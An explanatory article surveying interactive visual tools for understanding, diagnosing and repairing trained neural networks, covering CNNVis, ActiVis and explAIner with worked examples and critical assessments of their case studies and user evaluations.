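# Interactive tools for understanding, diagnosing and repairing trained neural networks

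## What it means to understand, diagnose and repair a network

Interactive tools for neural networks let a person look inside a trained model, find out why it fails, change it and check whether the change worked. Many early tools came from data visualization research and were linked charts for engineers. That literature has grown steadily since 2016. The survey *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (Wang, Liu and Zhang, 2023) covers only work that handles a model's data, yet it includes 143 papers from 2016 to 2022.

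Developers usually know how well a network scores long before they know how it reaches its answers, and the tools address this problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017) observed in *Towards Better Analysis of Machine Learning Models* that when developers don't understand how a network works, development tends to come down to slow trial and error.

### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units, called neurons, that stand in layers. An input such as a photograph enters as a list of numbers. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function *f*. The results become the inputs of the next layer. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the neuron's output is

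a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

The value *a* is the neuron's activation for that input. After training, the weights stay the same from one input to the next, but the activations change. In a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, the last layer gives each category a score, and the network's answer is the category with the highest score.

A training program sets the weights. It starts from random values, compares the network's outputs with the correct labels on a large set of examples, and shifts each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. After many passes, some neurons, or patterns across several neurons, respond reliably to a property of the input, called a feature, such as an edge, a patch of fur or a punctuation mark. According to *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018), high-performing networks have millions of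 weights and other learned numbers. Large language models now have many billions.

A fault in a trained network can't be traced to a line of code. A programmer whose tax program charges the wrong rate can step through the code to the line that sets the rate. The code that runs a network multiplies, adds and moves to the next layer in the same way whether the answer is right or wrong. Training changes only the values in memory and leaves that code as it was, as *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out. The AI executive Dario Amodei drew the same contrast in 2025, saying that ordinary software does what a person programmed it to do, whereas the makers of a generative AI system cannot say precisely why it sometimes errs when it usually succeeds. A wrong answer comes from many weights together, and most of them also contribute to right answers.

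Some faults are in code. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) traces root causes to the developer's program, the software framework underneath it or the training data. One of its cases comes from a developer's question on a programmers' forum. Her network performed badly because two lines of her script, for the error measure and the performance metric, were wrong. Correcting those lines does not change the network she has already trained, so she must train it again. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes program repair, which edits source code, from model repair, which adjusts the trained network.

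### The three stages

Liu and colleagues gave the field its usual vocabulary. They used the term "interactive model analysis" for a repeated process of understanding, diagnosis and refinement. Understanding meant learning why models behave as they do and why they differ from each other. Diagnosis meant finding out why training failed to converge on a stable solution or to reach acceptable performance. Refinement meant guiding experts in improving the network's performance and robustness.

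For understanding, Liu and colleagues describe a scatterplot by Rauber and colleagues that places test images of handwritten digits according to the activations of one hidden layer. After training, the digits form separate clumps that overlap much less than before, and many of the misclassified images lie outside their own digit's clump, including a 3 that looks very like a 5. For diagnosis, they describe a tool by Alsallakh and colleagues that shows how the scores for each class are distributed and which input features separate correct cases from errors, so that an expert can choose better features. Their own CNNVis, a visual tool for image classifiers, serves both understanding and diagnosis. For refinement, they cite a system by Paiva and colleagues that arranges training images on a tree by similarity. One user picked 43 images from the tree and trained a classifier that reached 97.43%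 accuracy, but Liu and colleagues give no score for a different choice of 43, so the result does not show how much the user's judgement added.

Diagnosis in this sense starts when a network visibly trains badly or scores poorly. A network that trained smoothly and scored well would not prompt a diagnosis, even if it had learned the wrong thing. Later authors used the term more broadly. In *explAIner*, Spinner, Schlegel and colleagues (2019) kept the three stages but wrote of diagnosing a model's limitations. They imagined a driving model with over 99% accuracy that always fails when there are birds in the sky.

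Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, found that machine-learning researchers disagree about what "bug" means. Some mean a programming error, others an especially damaging or inexplicable mistake on a test. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni define a bug as any contamination of the learning or prediction process that leads a model to wrong predictions or to "error-causing associations". The last part of this definition matters most for interactive tools because it means a model can be faulty before the error shows up. For example, researchers often train topic classifiers on a collection of newsgroup posts in which certain punctuation marks occur more often in one topic because of a few writers' habits. A classifier can score well by counting these marks. Such a cue, which predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the real task,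 is called a shortcut.

In the wider sense, diagnosis means finding a fault and its cause, whether the cause lies in the data, the architecture, the training or the learned features. The three names have lasted. Wang and colleagues call the tasks well recognised in visualization research, but Shixia Liu is an author of both papers, so this is not an independent assessment.

### Refinement and repair

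Refinement is any change meant to improve a model. For example, an engineer might add a million photographs to the training data and gain half a percentage point of accuracy without having any particular fault in mind. Repair is refinement that targets one identified fault. It succeeds if it removes the fault and leaves the model's other behaviour intact.

Work on automated repair states these two conditions formally. *PRUNE* (2025) starts from a set of inputs that the network gets wrong. The repaired network must get all of them right and still perform well on the remaining data. *NNrepair* (2021) builds both conditions into its search for new weights, using failing examples to guide the repair and examples that the network already gets right to limit how far the correction goes. The second condition is hard to meet because, as *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and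 Locality Guarantees* (2021) notes, changing a single weight can affect the network's output everywhere.

A person who wants to change a model has four main things to work on.

- The training data: add examples, correct labels or delete a misleading cue, then train again.
- The architecture: remove neurons or whole layers, or attach a small extra network that handles the failing inputs.
- The weights: continue training on selected examples, or adjust only the neurons that seem responsible.
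- The activations: switch off or alter certain values while the model runs. Steering, which changes activations in order to change the output, belongs here and leaves the weights untouched.

Developers can also improve a network by changing its training procedure. Following an earlier review, *IMPACTX* (2025) lists four places where an explanation of a model's behaviour can help to improve the model: the data, the features inside the network, the loss (the error measure that training tries to reduce) and the gradient (the signal that sets the direction each weight moves). Changes to the loss or the gradient affect the weights indirectly. For instance, a developer might add a penalty to the loss whenever the model relies on the background of a photograph.

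Correcting a network's faults without causing new errors appears to be uncommon, so anyone who claims to have done it should have checked for new errors. You et al. ran 16 automated repair methods on five image-classification datasets, with networks from 8 to 249 layers deep. Methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole model corrected 14.82% of the faults on average, compared with 7.32% for methods that adjust chosen neurons and 5.99% for methods that work on particular layers. The whole-model methods also did the most damage, changing the classification of 1.94% of test images from right to wrong, compared with 0.94% for the layer methods. Only 11 of the 63 combinations of method and dataset that could be scored corrected more than 5% of the faults without lowering overall accuracy. No person inspected the networks in these experiments, so the figures do not measure interactive tools.

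### What a single score can hide

One-shot evaluation means judging a finished model once, by aggregate scores such as accuracy on a fixed test set. It takes little effort and lets people who work separately compare their models on equal terms, but aggregate scores do not show which cases the model got wrong.

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cows and camels. In its training data the cows mostly stand on grass and the camels on sand, and the network has learned to use the ground as a shortcut. The test set holds 1,000 photographs. In 950 of them the ground agrees with the animal, and the network classifies all 950 correctly. The other 50 show cows on sand or camels on grass, and there it gets only 10 right. An engineer then repairs the model, with this result:

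| Correct answers | Ground agrees (950) | Ground disagrees (50) | All photographs (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model | 950 (100%) | 10 (20%) | 960 (96.0%) |
| Repaired model | 915 (96.3%) | 42 (84%) | 957 (95.7%) |

A team that judged the models by total accuracy would keep the faulty one, because the repaired model gets three fewer photographs right. The repair lost 35 correct answers in the large group but gained a net 32 among the 50 photographs that reveal the fault, where the number correct rose from 10 (20%) to 42 (84%). Chance could easily account for the small difference in the totals, but hardly for the rise among those 50.

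The ranking also depends on how often the shortcut fails in this test set. Here it fails on 5% of the photographs. If each model kept the same accuracy within the two groups, the repaired model would score higher once that share passed about 5.4%. If half the animals stood on the "wrong" ground, the faulty model would be right 60% of the time and the repaired one about 90%.

The 35 lost answers still matter because they are a side effect, an unwanted change in other behaviour caused by the repair. A farmer whose cows never leave the grass might reasonably prefer the old model, but the total alone doesn't show that there is a choice to make. The data also doesn't come divided into the 950 and the 50. The labels record only the animal, so nobody can calculate the 20% until somebody suspects that the ground matters.

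A staged workflow is meant to help people form that suspicion and then act on it. They cycle through understanding, diagnosis and refinement, checking the model after each change. The cow example shows only that a total can be misleading. Experiments are needed to determine whether working in stages leads to better models.

### Attribution, ablation and held-out data

An attribution is a score for how much a part of the input, or a component inside the network, contributed to an output. Attributions for a photograph often appear as a heatmap over the pixels, and those for a text as a number attached to each word. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe how Ribeiro and colleagues used word scores in 2016 to improve a simpler kind of text classifier, trained on the newsgroup posts. Crowd workers looked at the scores for ten predictions and marked words that should not have mattered, and the researchers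 deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. The classifier did better on new text after each of three rounds. Attributions can also mislead. According to *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), heatmaps for inputs of a kind the model never trained on can, in some settings, look much like those from a model that did train on them, so a person who relies on the heatmap alone may miss the problem.

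Ablation means switching off a component or feature, often by setting its activation to zero, to see how the output changes. Many attribution methods only estimate a component's contribution, whereas ablation tests the effect of removing it. If switching off the neurons that respond to sand stops the network from mistaking cows for camels, those neurons played a part in the mistake. An unchanged output is less conclusive, because other neurons may carry the same information. An engineer can also repair the network by leaving the component off permanently.

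Held-out data are examples that nobody has used in training or in choosing refinements. An engineer who discovers the ground shortcut by browsing the 1,000 test photographs, and then adjusts the repair until 42 of the 50 come out right, no longer has a test set, because the changes may fit those 50 photographs and little else. Liu and colleagues warned that letting experts view and refine the results of many test samples may encourage such overfitting. You and colleagues found that some studies of repair had used part of the test set to make the repair, and they separated their own data by purpose. For one standard set of small photographs, they used 45,000 for training, 5,000 for making the repair, 5,000 for choosing among repaired versions and 5,000 for the final test.

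Tools for this work differ greatly in form, but we can compare them by asking four questions. The first is what the tool shows, such as single predictions, groups of neurons or the training data. The second is who decides what counts as a fault. Developers seldom know enough to judge a classifier of medical records, as Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni remark, so doctors may decide instead, or the system's users may do so after release. The third is what the person, or the program acting for them, then changes. The fourth is how they check the change, including which data they use and whether they look for damage elsewhere.

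## An image classifier seen as a graph of neurons: CNNVis and ActiVis

CNNVis was an early attempt to support all three stages in one system. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016) built it over twelve months with six deep learning researchers, whom they met every two weeks, and describe it in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. These experts already had software that reported the training loss, the gradients and the features neurons learned. They still struggled to find out why a training run had failed, because the software didn't show what each neuron did for different categories of image or how the neurons worked together.

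The tool displays convolutional neural networks, a common design for image classification. In a convolutional layer, each neuron has a small window of weights that slides across the image, so it can respond to the same pattern wherever the pattern appears. The weighted sum at each position then usually passes through ReLU, f(x) = max(0, x), which sets negative values to zero. Pooling layers between the convolutional layers shrink the result, often by keeping only the largest value in each small region.

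One of the experts supplied the main test network, BaseCNN. It has ten convolutional layers in four groups, each ending in a pooling layer, followed by two layers in which every neuron connects to all the outputs of the previous layer. The team trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. The network misclassified about 11.3% of the 10,000 test images.

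### Fitting the network on a screen

CNNVis treats the network as a directed acyclic graph, in which each neuron is a node, each connection is an arrow towards the output, and no chain of arrows forms a loop. Recurrent networks feed outputs back in as inputs, so they don't fit this scheme. A large network has thousands of neurons per layer and millions of connections, too many to draw readably, so most of the design work went into deciding what to merge.

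The program first divides the layers into groups at the pooling layers and shows one representative layer from each group, which the user can expand. Within a layer it clusters neurons with similar activations, on the assumption that they play similar roles. Comparing activations image by image would take too long, so it averages them by class. If class c has N training images s₁ to s_N, the average activation of neuron n on that class is

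aₙ(c) = (1/N) · [aₙ(s₁) + aₙ(s₂) + … + aₙ(s_N)].

With ten classes, ten numbers describe each neuron, and a standard clustering algorithm groups neurons with similar numbers. Several neurons near the centre of each cluster then represent it.

CNNVis draws each cluster of neurons as a large rectangle with two alternative views. One view shows learned features. For each neuron, CNNVis finds the five image patches that activate it most strongly and displays the top one, drawn larger if the neuron is more important by a measure the user selects. Packing patches of different sizes into the smallest possible rectangle takes much longer as the number of patches grows. An existing algorithm packs 15 rectangles in under a tenth of a second but needs more than an hour for 25, so CNNVis splits the patches into small groups and packs each group separately.

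The other view is a matrix with a row for each neuron and a column for each class, where colour shows the average activation. The program orders the rows so that neighbouring neurons are as similar as possible, which makes groups with similar activation patterns visible as blocks. It keeps the columns in the same order for every cluster, so a user can compare clusters.

Liu and colleagues first bundled the lines representing connections by their geometry, but the experts objected that this did not group connections of similar weight. The final version uses biclustering, which finds a set of clusters in one layer that all connect, with similarly large weights, to a set of clusters in the next. It averages positive and negative weights separately, because weights of 0.8 and −0.8 would otherwise average to zero and look like no connection. The program starts with the strongest connections, bundles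 those within a chosen tolerance, removes them and repeats until only weak ones remain, which it hides by default. Green lines show positive weights and red lines show negative ones.

### Networks of different depth and width

In the first case study an expert compared BaseCNN with six variants, two of different depth and four of different width.

| Network | Difference from BaseCNN | Test error | Training loss | Test loss |
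|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaseCNN | none | 11.33% | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| ShallowCNN | 7 convolutional layers instead of 10 | 11.94% | not given | not given |
| DeepCNN | 20 convolutional layers | 14.77% | not given | not given |
| BaseCNN×4 | 4 times as many neurons per layer | 12.33% | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| BaseCNN×2 | twice as many | 11.47% | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| BaseCNN×0.5 | half as many | 12.61% | 0.34 | 0.40 |
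| BaseCNN×0.25 | a quarter as many | 17.39% | 0.65 | 0.53 |

He concentrated on trucks and automobiles, which look alike, and on what he called "impure" clusters, whose neurons respond most strongly to patches from different classes. Impure clusters are desirable in the lower layers, since both kinds of vehicle have wheels and the network should detect wheels, but they are a bad sign in the top layers, where the network has to tell the classes apart. The clusters in BaseCNN's top convolutional layer all looked pure. ShallowCNN had many more impure clusters in its top convolutional layer, and he inferred that the network was too shallow to separate similar classes.

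In DeepCNN he noticed several consecutive layers drawn almost entirely in green. The inputs to such a layer come from ReLUs and can't be negative, so positive weights produce positive sums, which the next ReLU passes on unchanged. This makes the layer almost linear, and a stack of linear layers can be replaced by a single one, since W₂(W₁x) equals (W₂W₁)x. He concluded that some of the layers were redundant. That may account for the higher error, but a plain network of this depth can also be hard to train, and without a training loss for DeepCNN the comparison isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

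The widest network had learned its training images almost perfectly but did worse on new ones, the usual sign of overfitting. In its lower layers, the expert saw the same image patch for several neurons, and he confirmed in the matrix that many of these neurons had nearly identical activations. In the narrowest network, he found impure clusters near the top. One contained three neurons that showed trucks and a fourth that showed an automobile, and the fourth responded about equally to both classes.

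He commented that he might learn from accuracy that a network overfits, but not which layer to narrow, and that CNNVis showed him candidates. Liu and colleagues do not report that he narrowed or shortened any network as a result, so the case covers only explanation.

Duplicate neurons, the sign he used, mean that a network has spare capacity, which may or may not do any harm. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016) ran a similar comparison in a workshop paper, *Interactive Demo*, using LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits. A version with four times as many convolutional neurons also had many near-duplicates in its first layer, but its test error was 0.87%, the same as the original's, and its test loss was slightly lower.

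### A training run that got stuck

The second case began with a real failure. Another expert had replaced BaseCNN's loss function with the hinge loss, which compares the score of the correct class with that of the predicted class. According to the 2016 text, he had also changed the function applied to the network's outputs. The loss fell to around 2.0 and stopped there, while the network was still inaccurate.

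He loaded a snapshot of the stuck network into CNNVis and coloured the connections by how much each weight was still changing. Beyond the top two layers the lines were almost too faint to see, and a line chart of the average change dropped sharply at the same place. When he recoloured the connections by the weights themselves, the overwhelming majority were negative. Some of the activation matrices were essentially blank. Their neurons output zero for every class because the inputs to their ReLUs were always negative, and the proportion of such neurons rose from the lower layers to the higher ones.

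From this he worked out the cause. Suppose a neuron receives the values 2 and 3, which can't be negative because they come from ReLUs, and has weights −0.5 and −1. The weighted sum z is −4, and the ReLU turns it into 0. Training adjusts each weight w in proportion to the gradient

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a) · f′(z) · x,

where L is the loss, a the neuron's output and x the input that w multiplies. Below zero the ReLU is flat, so f′(z) is 0 and the whole product is 0. If this happens for every image, the neuron's weights never move again.

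To fix this, he added batch normalization after each convolutional and fully connected layer. It rescales the sums before they reach the ReLU, so that they no longer fall mostly below zero. The retrained network had an error rate of 9.43%. He said he had long been inserting code to print debugging information and had eventually given up.

The diagnosis is convincing because he could see the negative inputs and zero outputs directly. It explains why training stayed stuck, but not how so many weights became negative in the first place. The final score beats BaseCNN's 11.3%, but it is harder to interpret because the new network differs from BaseCNN in both its loss function and its normalization, and Liu and colleagues give no result for a network with only one of these changes.

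### Refinement outside the tool

For the third stage, repair, CNNVis can help an expert decide what kind of change to make, but the expert has to make it outside the tool. CNNVis loads a trained network and its training images. Users can rearrange the visualization, for instance by dragging a neuron into another cluster, but this doesn't change the network. To add batch normalization, the expert had to edit the network's definition and retrain the network.

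The workshop paper describes another refinement in more detail. The expert wanted to improve BaseCNN and noticed that the weights in the third group of layers had changed unusually little. When he expanded the group, he found two clusters with no visible connections to the rest, containing neurons that were inactive for all ten classes. He proposed leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, so that an inactive neuron can still learn. Liu and colleagues trained the network with eight values of the constant, five times each from different random starting points. The mean error fell from 11.45% to 10.07% at the best value, 0.15. At the two highest values, 0.25 and 0.3, training failed.

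This is the best-supported result of the three cases because the runs were repeated, and the error at the best setting varied by only about 0.1 percentage points between them. The workshop paper mentions no held-out data for choosing the constant, so the true error may be slightly higher than 10.07%, though every setting that trained at all did better than the original. The paper also doesn't report whether the silent neurons became active, so leaky ReLU might have helped for some other reason.

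### ActiVis at Facebook

Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) designed *ActiVis* with over 15 researchers, engineers and data scientists at Facebook, whose models handled text and tables of numbers as well as images, sometimes with billions of training examples. ActiVis had to work with many kinds of model and fit into the company's existing platform, FBLearner Flow. A developer adds three function calls to a model's code, and anyone who then trains that model on the platform gets a link to the visualization.

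The overview in ActiVis is also a graph, but it shows the computation rather than individual neurons. Some nodes stand for operations, such as convolutions, and others for the data that operations take in or produce. Even without individual neurons, the graph often has more than 100 nodes. When the user clicks a data node, typically the one for the last hidden layer, a panel opens with that layer's activations.

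The panel contains a matrix whose columns are neurons and whose rows are single examples or subsets of examples. A subset's row shows each neuron's average activation across the subset. If A is a table of every example's activations and S is a table with a 1 wherever an example belongs to a subset, then SᵀA sums the activations for each subset, and dividing by the subset's size gives the averages. This calculation takes roughly as long as testing the model. A scatterplot beside the matrix places examples with similar activations close together.

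CNNVis averages over whole classes and, as Kahng and colleagues point out, doesn't let users feed in a single example. ActiVis lets users define almost any subset of the data, such as documents that contain a phrase, people over 20, or photographs in which a separate program has detected a dog. Kahng and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary user and a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they require. The model classifies "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" as a request for a description instead of a number. The user compares correct and incorrect examples row by row, suspects that the opening words cause the error, and creates a subset of all the questions that begin with "What is". Their activations show no clear pattern, so she decides to train new models that use longer sequences of words.

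ActiVis helps a user form a hypothesis about a fault, but the user must return to the platform and train another model to make a change. The users in the study stopped before that step. Kahng and colleagues held 60-minute sessions with three employees, who brought their own models and data. One of them, a data scientist, saw that some neurons never activated and that some very different texts produced surprisingly similar patterns. She decided to change the training settings, but there is no record of whether the model improved. Kahng and colleagues planned to study how the tool affected training over a longer period but had not yet done so.

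Some other systems of the time did let users change a network from within the tool. *Visual Analytics for Explainable Deep Learning* (Choo and Liu, 2018) cites ReVACNN, which lets users add or remove neurons during training, and DeepEyes, which lets them remove filters that rarely activate.

### What a few experts can show

Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, examined 52 papers on visual tools for machine learning, including those on CNNVis and ActiVis. All 52 relied on some kind of case study, and only 19 described or measured an effect on the model. They call success with one to three examples an "existence proof". It shows that the tool can help, but not whether it helps on average. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to study more cases and compare the results with what experts achieve without the tool.

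The stuck training run shows that CNNVis can help an expert diagnose a real problem. His usual methods had failed, but with CNNVis he found a specific cause that anyone with the network could verify. Nobody knows, however, how often CNNVis leads experts to a wrong cause, or how it compares with much simpler methods. A short script that counted the silent neurons in each layer would have exposed the same fault, if someone had thought to write it.

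Three of the six experts who advised on CNNVis also co-wrote the paper, and the case studies came from the same team's research. Subramonyam and Hullman found this overlap in several papers and warn that a tool can end up fitted to the people and problems it grew out of. They also warn that researchers who test on familiar data may build a tool that merely confirms what they already know. The CNNVis case studies, for example, confirm the known result that lower layers detect corners and stripes. Even careful readers can overstate the evidence. Subramonyam and Hullman write that batch normalization lowered the error by 9%, but 9.43% was the error that remained.

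### Whether a cluster can hide the faulty neuron

In the CNNVis cases, clustering helped because each fault affected many neurons. Neurons that output zero for every image have identical averages, so they fall into the same cluster and appear as a blank matrix. A fault in one or two neurons would be much harder to spot.

Averaging by class is the main reason. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 for 50 of 5,000 truck photographs, the ones with a certain dealer's logo, and 0 for the rest. Its average for trucks is 0.1, the same as if it had output 0.1 for every truck. Averages are even worse at revealing shortcuts. In the example of the cows and camels, a neuron that detects grass and one that detects the shape of a cow would both have high averages for cows and low ones for camels. CNNVis would probably put them in the same cluster, which would look pure by the expert's criterion.

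The display then favours typical neurons, because it shows those nearest the centre of the cluster. An odd neuron lies at the edge, and if its connections are weak, the display hides them too. Users can still expand a layer, read the matrix row by row and look through a neuron's five top patches. If all five showed grass, an alert user might become suspicious. One expert did notice a colour-detecting neuron among neurons that responded to black and white patterns, and moved it. But two experts at first mistook a whole cluster for a single neuron, and so read the patches of several neurons as the features of one. Liu and colleagues did not run the direct test, which would have been to plant a faulty neuron in a network and see whether users found it.

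ActiVis handles the grass better, because a user can compare images of cows on grass with images of cows on sand and see which neurons respond to the ground. But she must first suspect that the ground matters, and either the data must record the type of ground or a program must detect it. The tool also loads only about 1,000 examples by default, so rare cases may be missing unless she adds them. An engineer at Facebook asked whether ActiVis could suggest interesting subsets automatically, which Kahng and colleagues left for future work.

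## Separate stages and a shared workspace: explAIner and iNNspector

CNNVis and ActiVis both stopped helping at the point where users wanted to change the model. Spinner and three colleagues at the University of Konstanz tried to go further with explAIner, which takes the user from a first look at a network to suggestions for improving it and keeps a record along the way. They use the name for both a conceptual framework, meant to describe any tool of this kind, and a program that implements part of it.

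Many explanation methods already existed, but most were stand-alone prototypes that didn't fit into a developer's daily work. Most of the people Spinner and colleagues interviewed knew the general idea of explainable AI but had little experience with its tools.

### Model states and explainers

The framework describes development as a path through model states. A model state is one configuration of a trained model, with particular values for its weights and other settings. All the states that a model could take make up its search space, and any operation that changes a property of the model is a transition function,

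f: MS₁ → MS₂,

where MS₁ is the state before the change and MS₂ the state after it. Retraining a network moves it to another state in the same search space. A new architecture counts as a different model, with a search space of its own.

An explainer is any component that takes in one or more model states and produces either an explanation or a transition function. An explanation, which may be a picture, text or a simpler model that imitates the network, helps with understanding and diagnosis, while a transition function is used for refinement. LIME, a well-known explainer, feeds the network altered versions of a single input, records the outputs and fits a linear model to them. The linear model's coefficients indicate which parts of the input mattered most.

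Explainers differ in how many inputs and how much of the network they cover. LIME explains one prediction at a time and treats the network as a single block between input and output. A chart of one layer's weights holds for every input but covers only that layer. Someone tracing a fault may well need both, because LIME can show that the network relied on the wrong pixels but not which layer is responsible.

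Both are single-model explainers. Multi-model explainers take several model states as input, either to compare them or to derive a further change. In Spinner and colleagues' example workflow, the user views a visualization of the original model and receives a proposed change. She then compares the old and new versions, uses the comparison to derive another version and finishes with an automatic report.

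A multi-model explainer would be the natural place to check a repair. For the classifier of cows and camels, it could compare the original and repaired versions on photographs where the ground doesn't match the animal, and on the rest. The framework doesn't require this check, only that a transition lead to a state that suits the problem better. It relies on the user's quality measures to detect side effects.

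### Eight mechanisms and a record of decisions

Some functions are useful at every stage, so the framework places them around the explainers. Spinner and colleagues group them into eight "global monitoring and steering mechanisms".

| Mechanism | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Model quality monitoring | Track accuracy, bias and uncertainty from one model state to the next |
| Data shift scoring | Measure whether incoming data still resemble the training data, for example to decide when to retrain |
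| Search space exploration | Guide the user to promising changes, for example by trying several and showing the results before she applies one |
| Comparative analytics | Compare model states and choose between them |
| XAI strategies | Decide the order and medium of explanations and check that the user has understood them |
| Provenance tracking | Record the sequence of the user's decisions |
| Reporting and trust building | Help the user justify her decisions to other people |
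| Knowledge generation | Let users learn from the model, and the model from its users |

A developer improving a model usually tries changes, drops some and goes back to older versions. A week later, she may not remember which heatmap led to which change. Provenance tracking addresses this problem. Spinner and colleagues suggest that a tool could draw the history of a session as a tree, with a branch wherever the user tried something else.

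Their program's simpler solution is the provenance bar, a strip that stays on the screen when the user opens another part of the program or switches to another model. She can save anything interesting there as a small card and add a note. Later she can arrange the cards in order, annotate them further and export them as a report. A colleague who reads the report can see what she found, what she changed in response, and what the same explainers showed after the change.

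Spinner and colleagues considered recording everything automatically but left the choice to the user, so that the bar would contain only important findings. This keeps the report short, but a card exists only if the user thought at the time that a finding was worth saving, so the report may omit refinements that the user tried and abandoned. A reader needs to know about them to judge the final score, because the best score from thirty attempts on the same test images is partly luck. An automatic log would at least record the number of attempts.

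### One tab for each stage

Spinner and colleagues built the program as an extension of TensorBoard, the web dashboard that many developers already used to track how models written with the TensorFlow library trained. They added three tabs named after the stages and a fourth for reporting. The developer writes and trains the model in Python as usual and adds a function that saves the model, its graph of operations and the values that flow through it.

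The Understanding tab shows this graph. Pointing at a node brings up a short description, and clicking on it opens an illustrated article about that kind of component, with links to further reading. The articles explain what a convolution or an optimizer is in general, but not what this particular network has learned.

The Diagnosis tab shows the same graph beside a toolbox of explainers. To use LIME, the user picks an input, and the program runs the saved model on it and returns the prediction and the explanation. Other explainers apply to a single node and show, for instance, how the distribution of its values changed during training. The program can also highlight nodes that differ markedly from others of the same type. A second card beside each result describes how the explainer works and how to read its output.

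The Refinement tab lists recommended changes, which the program selects using rules of thumb based on the network's architecture, the user's apparent task and her earlier findings. Each recommendation comes with a summary of how the change works and why it might help. Some are meant to improve accuracy, others to make the model smaller or faster. In the framework's terms, these are transition functions, but in practice they are written advice. To follow it, the user has to change the model in her Python code and train it again, much as the users of CNNVis did.

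### A misread seven

Spinner and colleagues demonstrate the program on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A network has misclassified a seven, and the user applies two attribution methods to the image. The first, saliency, colours each pixel by how strongly a small change in it would affect the network's score. The second, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), distributes the score backwards through the layers until every pixel has a share.

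The user saves both heatmaps to the provenance bar. The program then recommends convolutional layers, and she applies the recommendation. When she runs LRP and saliency on the same image again, the heatmaps focus on the relevant parts of the digit. The provenance bar now holds five cards, with the recommendation in the middle and two heatmaps on each side.

The cards make her reasoning easy to follow, but they don't show that the heatmaps contributed much to it. Convolutional layers are the usual choice for images, so a rule based only on the task and the architecture could have recommended adding them to any image classifier that lacked them.

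The example is also better described as refinement than repair. The user replaced the whole network with one of a more suitable design, and a stronger network would probably have read many difficult digits correctly, including this one. Spinner and colleagues give no figures for other sevens or for digits that the old network got right. The example also doesn't quite fit their definition of a transition as a move within one model's search space, because convolutional layers change the architecture and so lead to a different model.

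### Nine users and the request to merge two stages

Spinner and colleagues tested the program in nine sessions of about an hour each. Two participants were novices, doctoral students in computer science who had never built a neural network. Two were model users, doctoral students who analysed linguistic data but had no experience of deep learning. The other five were developers, two from industry and three students, who all knew TensorFlow and TensorBoard.

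A researcher sat with each participant, introduced the program and then let them use it themselves. Participants thought aloud as they worked through understanding, diagnosis and refinement on two networks trained on MNIST, one simple and one complex. They could return to an earlier stage. If someone spent too long on one task, the researcher asked a question to steer them to the next.

Most participants agreed with the three stages, but four of the nine wanted to merge understanding and diagnosis, according to a supplement in which Spinner and colleagues list every participant's comments. One participant wanted an additional stage for building the model, and one wanted to refine the model independently of the explanations.

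Spinner and colleagues replied that the framework already allows for this to some degree, because users can shorten, skip or repeat any stage. They added that understanding often matters more to novices than to other users.

The reply works for the framework but less well for the program. The program's Understanding tab held general articles, while every tool that showed what a particular network had learned was under Diagnosis. Someone who wanted to know how the network recognized a seven had to open the Diagnosis tab, even if she suspected no fault. Skipping the Understanding tab would not have changed that. Another comment in the supplement was that people who had written the model's code didn't need an understanding stage. This is fair if the stage only offers articles about components, but people who wrote the code still need help understanding what the network learned in training.

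It is still useful to distinguish understanding from diagnosis, even when both happen on the same screen. Diagnosis usually starts from a wrong answer, and a developer who examines only errors could easily miss a shortcut. She is more likely to find it if she also examines how the network reaches its correct answers.

According to the supplement, six of the nine participants distrusted the explainers' results, and the model users were less concerned than the others. Spinner and colleagues had tried to build confidence with the descriptions on the second card, and they proposed adding visualizations of how an explainer reached its result. But a user can understand how LIME works and still not know whether its explanation of a particular image is right. Covering the pixels that LIME marks as important and seeing whether the prediction changes would test this directly.

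Participants had mixed opinions of the Refinement tab. Some were enthusiastic and suggested further options, such as adding data or changing the training settings. Participants described refinement by click as impressive but doubtful in two comments, and as unrealistic in another. According to Spinner and colleagues, the sceptics thought such a tool would be useful but weren't convinced that anyone could make it good enough. Participants often rated refinement as the stage with the most potential and the hardest to implement.

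Every participant liked the provenance bar. Most asked for ways to group cards or compare the results on them, and one wanted to rerun the explainers on the saved cards with a new model. That would have made the cards a simple regression test, a set of checks that a developer repeats after each change.

Spinner and colleagues also used the sessions to check whether their framework covered what the program lacked. They concluded that it largely did, but the eight mechanisms are so broad that almost any suggestion fits one of them. When a participant proposed using explanations to market a model, the researchers counted this as reporting and trust building. The suggestions are therefore useful for improving the program but weak evidence that the framework is complete.

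### Debugging as a single process

TensorBoard made the work easier at first, but each tab had its own data source, which made shared features such as the provenance bar hard to build. Thilo Spinner and colleagues concluded that a complete workflow would need its own software. Spinner and two co-authors then spent more than two years on iNNspector, a separate application. In his doctoral thesis, *Visual, Interactive Deep Model Debugging* (2024), Spinner gives another reason for building a separate application. Explanation methods can expose a fault in a model's behaviour but often fail to connect it with a cause in the architecture, so developers have to guess.

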